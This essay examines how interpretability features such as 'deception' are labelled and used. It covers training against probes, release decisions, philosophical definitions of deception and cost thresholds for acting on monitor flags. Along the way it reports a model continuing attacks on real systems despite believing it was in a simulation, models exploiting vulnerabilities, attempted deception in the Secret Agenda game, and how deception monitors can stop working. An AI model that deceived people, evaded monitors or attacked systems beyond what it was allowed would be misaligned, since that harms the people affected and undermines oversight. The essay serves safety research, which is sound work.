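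Anthropic's stated practice for Mythos Preview is close to the critics' position. Anthropic says that it never used feature activations as a direct training signal, but that it sometimes fixed training problems that the features had revealed. The features therefore still influence training indirectly, but this puts much less pressure on the model than a penalty at every training step. The fix can also address the cause of the problem. For example, if a "guilt" feature fires because a task requires a missing tool, the developer can supply the tool.

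One argument for training on internals is that all training relies on imperfect measures. Developers reward behaviour that looks good to a grader, and models learn to exploit the grader's mistakes. Another is that some goals are hard to specify by behaviour alone. A developer may want a model to be honest because it represents honesty as required, not because it has noticed a test, but the model could give the same answers in either case.

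Goodfire's 2026 essay *Intentionally designing the future of AI* acknowledges that naive training against a probe stops the probe from working without changing the behaviour. It proposes using different interpretability tools for training and testing. Training needs tools that use little compute, such as sparse autoencoders, while a test before release can use slower tools that need more compute, such as activation oracles. The essay says this solution is hypothetical and would need extensive testing before anyone used it on a leading model. It adds that tools built on the same assumptions about how models represent concepts may fail together.

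The proposal depends on a reliable second set of tools, and neither activation oracles nor verbalizers are reliable enough yet. If a sparse autoencoder and an oracle gave conflicting results about whether a trained model was deceptive, the developer would have no obvious way to tell which was right.

The post that quotes Yudkowsky argues more narrowly that the practice can avoid the most direct form of the problem if the reward doesn't update the part of the system that the interpretability tool reads. Prasad and colleagues' frozen copy meets this condition during training, although the post's author warns that things can still go wrong in subtler ways.

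The risk of this practice depends largely on whether people can check the result without looking inside the model. For hallucination, they can look up the facts, so they will notice if a probe has stopped working. For toxicity, they can read the replies. Deception is the hardest case, because a monitor for it is most valuable when people can't tell from the output that the model is deceiving them. In that situation, they also can't tell whether the model is honest when the probe detects no deception. Good results on hallucination therefore justify further study of the method, but not yet training a model against its developer's only deception monitor.

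### Labels in release decisions

Developers could also use labelled features to decide whether a model is safe to release. Anthropic, however, says it restricted access to Mythos Preview because tests showed that the model could find and exploit unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and web browsers. It adds that its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it handles severe risks, did not require the restriction.

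That policy does require Anthropic to discuss how a significantly more capable model's "capabilities and propensities" affect its earlier risk assessment. Labelled features could count as evidence about propensities, alongside the model's behaviour. But Anthropic's moderate confidence that Mythos Preview couldn't have hidden serious misalignment during the assessment is based on behavioural tests of its ability to keep secrets. In one test, the model had to protect a password while another model tried to extract it.

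Wang and colleagues at OpenAI propose a more limited use for features, as part of an early-warning system that flags possible misalignment or guides a search for it. A rule that blocked a release whenever a "deception" feature exceeded some threshold would need a much better label. Researchers usually train a new dictionary for each model, so features labelled "deception" in two models may respond to different things, and the threshold would not carry over. The rule would also give developers a reason to prefer whichever "deception" feature had the lowest reading. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of using interpretability for safety, and passing such a test could produce it.

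A more workable rule would specify a test instead of a label. It could require the developer to show how often a monitor fires on the finished model's answers that are known to be deceptive, and how often on matched honest ones. An outside evaluator could choose the examples and withhold them from the developer until training is over.

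## What justifies calling a feature good or bad

To test a monitor on deceptive and honest answers, an evaluator first has to decide which answers are deceptive. This is easy when a model gives a false delivery date despite having the right one. It is harder when a model bluffs in a game or writes a true sentence that most customers misread. These harder cases depend on what "deceptive" means and on which ways of misleading people are wrong, so more activation data won't settle them.

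### Words that describe and judge at once

Philosophers call "good", "bad", "right" and "wrong" thin concepts because they evaluate an act but barely describe it. Words like "selfish" and "cruel" express thick concepts, which do both. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts*, Bernard Williams introduced the term "thick concept" in 1985 for concepts such as treachery, brutality and courage. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* explains that he thought their use was both "guided by the world" and "action-guiding". For example, an act is selfish only if the person puts their own interests ahead of other people's, and calling it selfish usually gives someone a reason not to do it.

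Thick words, which both describe and evaluate, can lead people from a description to a verdict without an argument. In 1958, the philosopher Philippa Foot gave the example of a remark that causes offence by showing a lack of respect. Such a remark is rude, and if it is rude, it seems to be bad in some way. Similarly, someone might reason that a model said something false to make a user believe it, so it deceived the user, so it did something bad. A common reply to Foot uses words whose values many people reject. For example, someone can agree that a dance is an overt sexual display without concluding that it is bad, even though calling it "lewd" usually implies that it is. Likewise, someone can accept every measurement behind a "deception" label and still ask what was wrong with the model's conduct.

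Philosophers disagree about whether a thick concept can be split into a neutral description and a separate judgement. One test is to deny the judgement and see whether the sentence still makes sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it sounds wrong to call mocking an insecure person cruel "and not bad in any way for it". But "the striker's feint was deceptive, and not bad in any way for it" sounds fine. So "deceptive" is easier to split than "cruel", and a researcher who defines it carefully can use it without condemning anything. "Treacherous", "toxic" and "evil" are more like "cruel". For the "treacherous turns" feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, a label that describes going back on a deal would be safer than keeping "treacherous" and defining it carefully.

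John McDowell doubted that evaluative words can in general be split into a neutral description and a value judgement. He argued that people who can't enter into a community's values, even in imagination, couldn't learn to apply its evaluative words correctly to new cases. If he is right, no neutral description that such people could understand would pick out the same cases. This is a particular problem for "harmful". A racist joke, a pirated cartoon and instructions for making a bomb have little in common apart from somebody's judgement that they do harm. A feature that fired on all three, and on new cases that the same person would call harmful, would be tracking that person's judgement. A model could learn such a feature from human text and from its developer's training.

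Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka argued in 2009 that the description and the judgement in a value-laden word may be separable even if outsiders can't predict how people use the word. On their analysis, calling a distribution "just" means that it is good and that it has some unspecified properties that make any distribution with them good. People use their values to fill in this incomplete description. Whether or not the two are separable, nobody can apply "harmful" to a new case without relying on some standard of harm.

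### Deception with and without intention

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* gives the traditional definition of deceiving as intentionally causing someone to have a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. In 1977, Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan proposed a much broader definition, which includes causing or allowing someone to hold a false belief or to go without a true one, whether or not anybody intends it. Suppose Steffi tells Paul about a talk on "Lewis and the Christians", meaning the philosopher David Lewis, but Paul thinks of C. S. Lewis. She has deceived him under the broad definition but not the traditional one.

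*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) discusses a behavioural definition of AI deception. On this definition, a model deceives if it persistently gives misleading answers that users predictably misinterpret, whatever its internal "motivations".

Suppose a shop's AI assistant tells customers, "Your refund has been processed." In the shop's software, "processed" means approved, and the money arrives ten days later. Nearly every customer takes this to mean the money is already in their account. If the model is only repeating a phrase from the help pages, it deceives customers under the behavioural definition but not under the traditional one, which requires an intent to make them believe something false. The table compares this with other cases.

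| What the assistant does | Traditional | Behavioural | Chisholm and Feehan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats "processed" from the help pages, and customers misread it | No | Yes | Yes |
| Regularly chooses "processed" so that customers will misread it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gives one customer a wrong date because the order record is wrong | No | No | Yes |
| Openly refuses to reveal another customer's address | No | No | Yes |
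| States a false date to a customer who knows the right one | No | No | No |

The open refusal counts as deception only under the broadest definition, which many philosophers would reject. Keeping someone from learning the capital of Estonia is different from misleading them into believing it is Riga. The features that Lim and colleagues found for keeping a secret word belong in the same category as the open refusal.

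In the last row, the assistant may have lied, but it deceived nobody, because deceiving someone requires success. This also applies to many safety tests. In the Secret Agenda game, the transcript was written in advance and the model had no real opponents to mislead, so "attempted deception" would be more accurate than "deception".

Researchers can establish deception in the behavioural sense by asking users what they believed, without looking inside the model. Williams and colleagues point out that anyone hoping to detect deception from a model's internals presupposes a richer notion of deception, one that depends on internal states. Researchers then need evidence that the model has something like beliefs and intentions, and whether it does is highly controversial.

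Researchers can obtain some of this evidence. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) adapts three conditions for saying that activations represent a property. The activations must carry information about the property, the model must use that information, and the activations must be able to misrepresent the property. For the refund, researchers could check that the activations carry information about the ten-day delay and that removing that information changes the answer. They could then insert activations from a same-day refund and see whether the model treats the delayed refund as same-day. Passing these tests would be good evidence that the model represents the delay, but not that it wants customers to overlook it.

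### When concealment is justified

Even deception in the full, intentional sense isn't always wrong. Some philosophers include wrongness in the definition of lying. For Hugo Grotius, a lie violates the hearer's right to judge freely, so nobody can lie to a person who has consented to hear untruths. On his view, a bluff at poker isn't a lie. The Secret Agenda speeches are less clear, because bluffing is part of the original game but the prompt contained an unenforced rule against lying. Most philosophers leave wrongness out of the definition and argue for it separately, which makes their disagreements easier to see.

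Williams and colleagues apply the same point to circuits. They imagine researchers finding three that all conceal information the model has:

- One detects a regulator's checks and hides the model's ability to produce malware.
- Another withholds the home addresses of public figures.
- A third withholds diagnostic information from a user with sharp chest pain and difficulty breathing, and sends them to emergency care.

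Standard methods might label all three circuits "deceptive". Williams and colleagues would remove the malware circuit, keep and perhaps strengthen the address circuit, and keep the medical circuit while making sure it recognises emergencies accurately.

They suggest four factors for telling such cases apart: how much the concealment harms the interests of the person deceived, whether that person has a right to know, whether the concealment has a paternalistic justification, and what norms of trust apply between the two sides. A regulator has a right to know about the malware, but a stranger has no right to know a politician's address. The justification for the medical circuit is paternalistic, since information is withheld for the user's own good.

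Better description would settle some cases without any ethics. A model that says "I don't give out home addresses" creates no false belief, so "deceptive" is the wrong word under the traditional definition. If it says "I don't have that address" when it does, it is lying to protect someone's privacy, and evaluating that lie requires the four factors.

The medical example also shows why it is risky to judge a circuit good or bad. Sending a frightened patient to hospital is sensible, but the same response could obstruct a doctor asking about a patient already in intensive care. The circuit is the same in both conversations, but the user's interests and right to know differ. Calling part of a model good or bad is therefore shorthand for a judgement about its effects across many uses. For Mythos Preview's "unsafe and risky code" feature, that judgement would have to include both the misconduct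 and the refusals it seems to promote.

Williams and colleagues argue that ethical frameworks can make the reasons for deciding which deceptions are justified "public and contestable". Two people who accept all four factors can still weigh them differently, but they can identify the factor they disagree about. Williams and colleagues don't claim that ethicists are better than other people at making these decisions.

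### How the purpose of a label affects the evidence it needs

Values also influence how people explain a network, before anyone judges its features good or bad. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that the best explanation depends on the concepts the interpreter already has, which makes it theory-laden, and on what the interpreter wants to do with it, which makes it value-laden. For example, anyone who uses a sparse autoencoder has already accepted a theory that features are sparse and linear. Someone who wants to guarantee a model's safety also needs a more precise explanation than someone who wants to steer it roughly.

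Even so, some labels are better than others. A fraud investigator might call a feature "possible concealment" and a publisher might call it "plots with secrets", because they want to find different things. But the label doesn't change how often the feature fires on false answers, which can be counted. Ayonrinde and Jaburi themselves think an explanation can match a model's internal mechanisms more or less closely.

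Richard Rudner's *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) argues that deciding when the count is convincing enough is partly an ethical decision. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must judge that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be. Philosophers call this problem inductive risk. The paper *Inductive Risk* quotes Heather Douglas's 2009 version, in which scientists should consider the social and ethical consequences of error and "set burdens of proof accordingly".

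Suppose *p* is the probability that a flagged answer is deceptive, *F* is the cost of a false alarm and *M* is the cost of a miss. Acting on the flag has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*F*, and ignoring it has an expected cost of *pM*. Acting is cheaper when

$$p > \frac{F}{F + M}$$

Suppose a shop counts a model's answer as deceptive if it contradicts an order record in the model's prompt, and 100 of 10,000 answers are deceptive. A feature fires on 90 of those 100 and on 198 (2%) of the 9,900 honest answers. Of the 288 flagged answers, 90 are deceptive, or about 31%.

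The shop can use the flags to choose which answers a reviewer reads, or it can publish a report that describes the flagged answers as deceptive. The costs per answer are very different:

| Use of the flag | Cost of a false alarm | Cost of a miss | Threshold | Decision at 31% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending the answer to a reviewer | $20 | $1,980 | 1% | Send it |
| Calling the answer deceptive in public | $1,800 | $200 | 90% | Don't call it deceptive yet |

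Ignoring a flag costs about $619 on average, compared with $14 for reading an honest answer unnecessarily. Publishing the accusation without a review costs about $1,238 on average, compared with $63 for leaving it out. The monitor and the report can therefore justifiably have different thresholds, even though both rely on the same feature and probability.

The reviewers can provide the stronger evidence the report needs. If they confirm 85 of the 90 deceptive answers and wrongly confirm 4 of the 198 honest ones, about 96% of the confirmed answers are deceptive. The shop can then publicly describe those answers as deceptive.

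The thresholds also depend on whose losses count. Customers might bear most of the $1,980 loss, and the shop only the $20 cost of handling a complaint. If the shop counts only its own losses, its threshold for reading an answer rises from 1% to 50%, and it will ignore flags that are right 31% of the time. The shop has then made an ethical choice to disregard its customers' losses, while the feature and its accuracy are unchanged.

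One objection to Rudner is that scientists should report probabilities and leave decisions to the people who act on them. This is good advice for labels, since "31% of flagged answers were deceptive" is more useful than "deception detected". But it doesn't remove the problem, because someone still has to decide whether the sample is good enough to publish the 31%. A dictionary entry containing only the word "deception" also gives readers no probability.

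### Motives that have no human name

Calling a feature good or bad assumes that the model's internal distinctions roughly match our words. In *Xeno-Interpretability* (September 2026), Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues question this assumption, suggesting that a model may use distinctions for which people have no adequate concept. A person may correctly call an action deceptive or self-preserving even though the internal variable that caused it combines oversight, uncertainty, available tools and progress on the task in a way that matches neither word.

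In one hypothetical example, the same feature fires on dialogues in which someone makes a false promise, on music that seems about to reach its final chord but goes elsewhere, on laws with an exception that alters what the rule means, and on programs in which a late branch alters the outcome. The label "expectation violation" would fit these cases only approximately. A labelling model given mostly the dialogues might well label the feature "deception".

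Researchers may rarely notice such features because they search with probes and contrast vectors, which start from human concepts and so find the parts of a model that overlap with those concepts. Pierucci and colleagues write that the resulting literature is not "an unbiased census" of what models represent.

The paper's mathematical argument is weaker evidence than it may seem. A system with *N* internal states has 2 to the power *N* ways of dividing them into two groups, so 20 states allow more than a million. People could never name all the divisions in a real model, but most of them are arbitrary. The paper gives only hypothetical examples and accepts that only experiments can show whether a trained model uses any divisions that people can't understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture the opposite, that people can understand everything important in such a model, but they don't argue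 that this is true either.

Ordinary psychological words can fit a model's behaviour poorly. In 2026, Anthropic investigated cases in which Claude models had been told that they were in simulated cybersecurity environments but could reach real systems. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, yet making it clearer that the environment was real did not reliably stop the attacks. Anthropic warned against inferring what the model "believed" from its written reasoning alone. Pierucci and colleagues say this is a reason to doubt that "it believed it was a simulation" explains the behaviour, though not evidence of an alien concept.

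Oversight needs human categories because it exists to protect people from harms they care about. Pierucci and colleagues agree that the familiar categories "remain indispensable for evaluation and governance". "Poisonous" is a similar category. It groups mushrooms by the harm they do to people who eat them, although their toxins differ and work in different ways. Food inspectors need this category, even though a doctor has to know the toxin to choose a treatment.

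A regulator who wants to stop a model from misleading customers can judge its answers without knowing which categories the model uses internally. An engineer who wants to prevent the behaviour by suppressing a feature needs to know what causes it. If the model's categories don't match the human concept of deception, suppressing the feature labelled "deception" may leave much of the cause in place. This possible mismatch therefore matters more for causal claims about features than for judgements about what models do.

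### Better labelling practice

Neutral codes are the simplest way to keep judgements out of labels, and they follow McDermott's advice. They also suit features that nobody can interpret yet. Pierucci and colleagues distinguish designating a feature, or identifying which one is under study, from interpreting it. Researchers can locate a feature by its code, measure it and steer it before they agree on what it represents. Codes are especially useful when people judge results, because a reviewer who sees "20,417 was active" has less reason to read guilt into a transcript than one who sees "strategic manipulation was active". However, codes are useless on their own for searching a large dictionary of features.

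Labels that state only the topic are searchable and match what automatic labelling usually tests. "Text about people misleading each other" is a better default than "deception", because it doesn't suggest that the model is misleading anyone. But a topic label can still contain a loaded word, as "text about treachery" does. It also leaves out useful information when researchers have good evidence of what the feature causes, as they do for the "toxic persona" feature.

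A label could instead come with a grade of evidence for each claim. One overall grade would be misleading, because a feature can pass a steering test and fail as a detector. For the shop's feature, the entry might look like this:

| Part of the entry | Feature 20,417 |
|---|---|
| Topic | Text about people misleading each other, checked at all activation strengths |
| Detection | Fires on 90% of answers that contradict the order record and 2% of those that agree with it |
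| Causal effect | Not tested |
| Attitude | Not tested |
| Applies to | This version of the model only |

The entry is longer than a word, so people may quote only the topic. Headlines about Berg and colleagues' experiment soon left out that the features were also about roleplay. The topic line therefore has to be accurate on its own.

Using several labellers helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose three language models each apply the label "deception" to 10% of the features that don't deserve it. If their mistakes are independent, all three will mislabel only 0.1% of those features. If a shared habit accounts for eight of the ten percentage points, all three will mislabel at least 8%. Adding people with different jobs and values would help more than adding another similar model. If two people agree about what happens in every passage but only one calls it manipulation, they probably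 differ over values, and showing them more passages won't resolve the disagreement.

The remaining remedy is to state the ethical standard openly, preferably in the document that sets out what to do about a feature rather than in the label. The shop could publish its definition of a deceptive answer, say which kinds of concealment it permits and why, and list the costs behind its thresholds. The published standard might still be a bad one, but a customer who thinks the shop undervalues customers' losses could then challenge the $20 figure directly, without arguing about whether the model is "deceptive".
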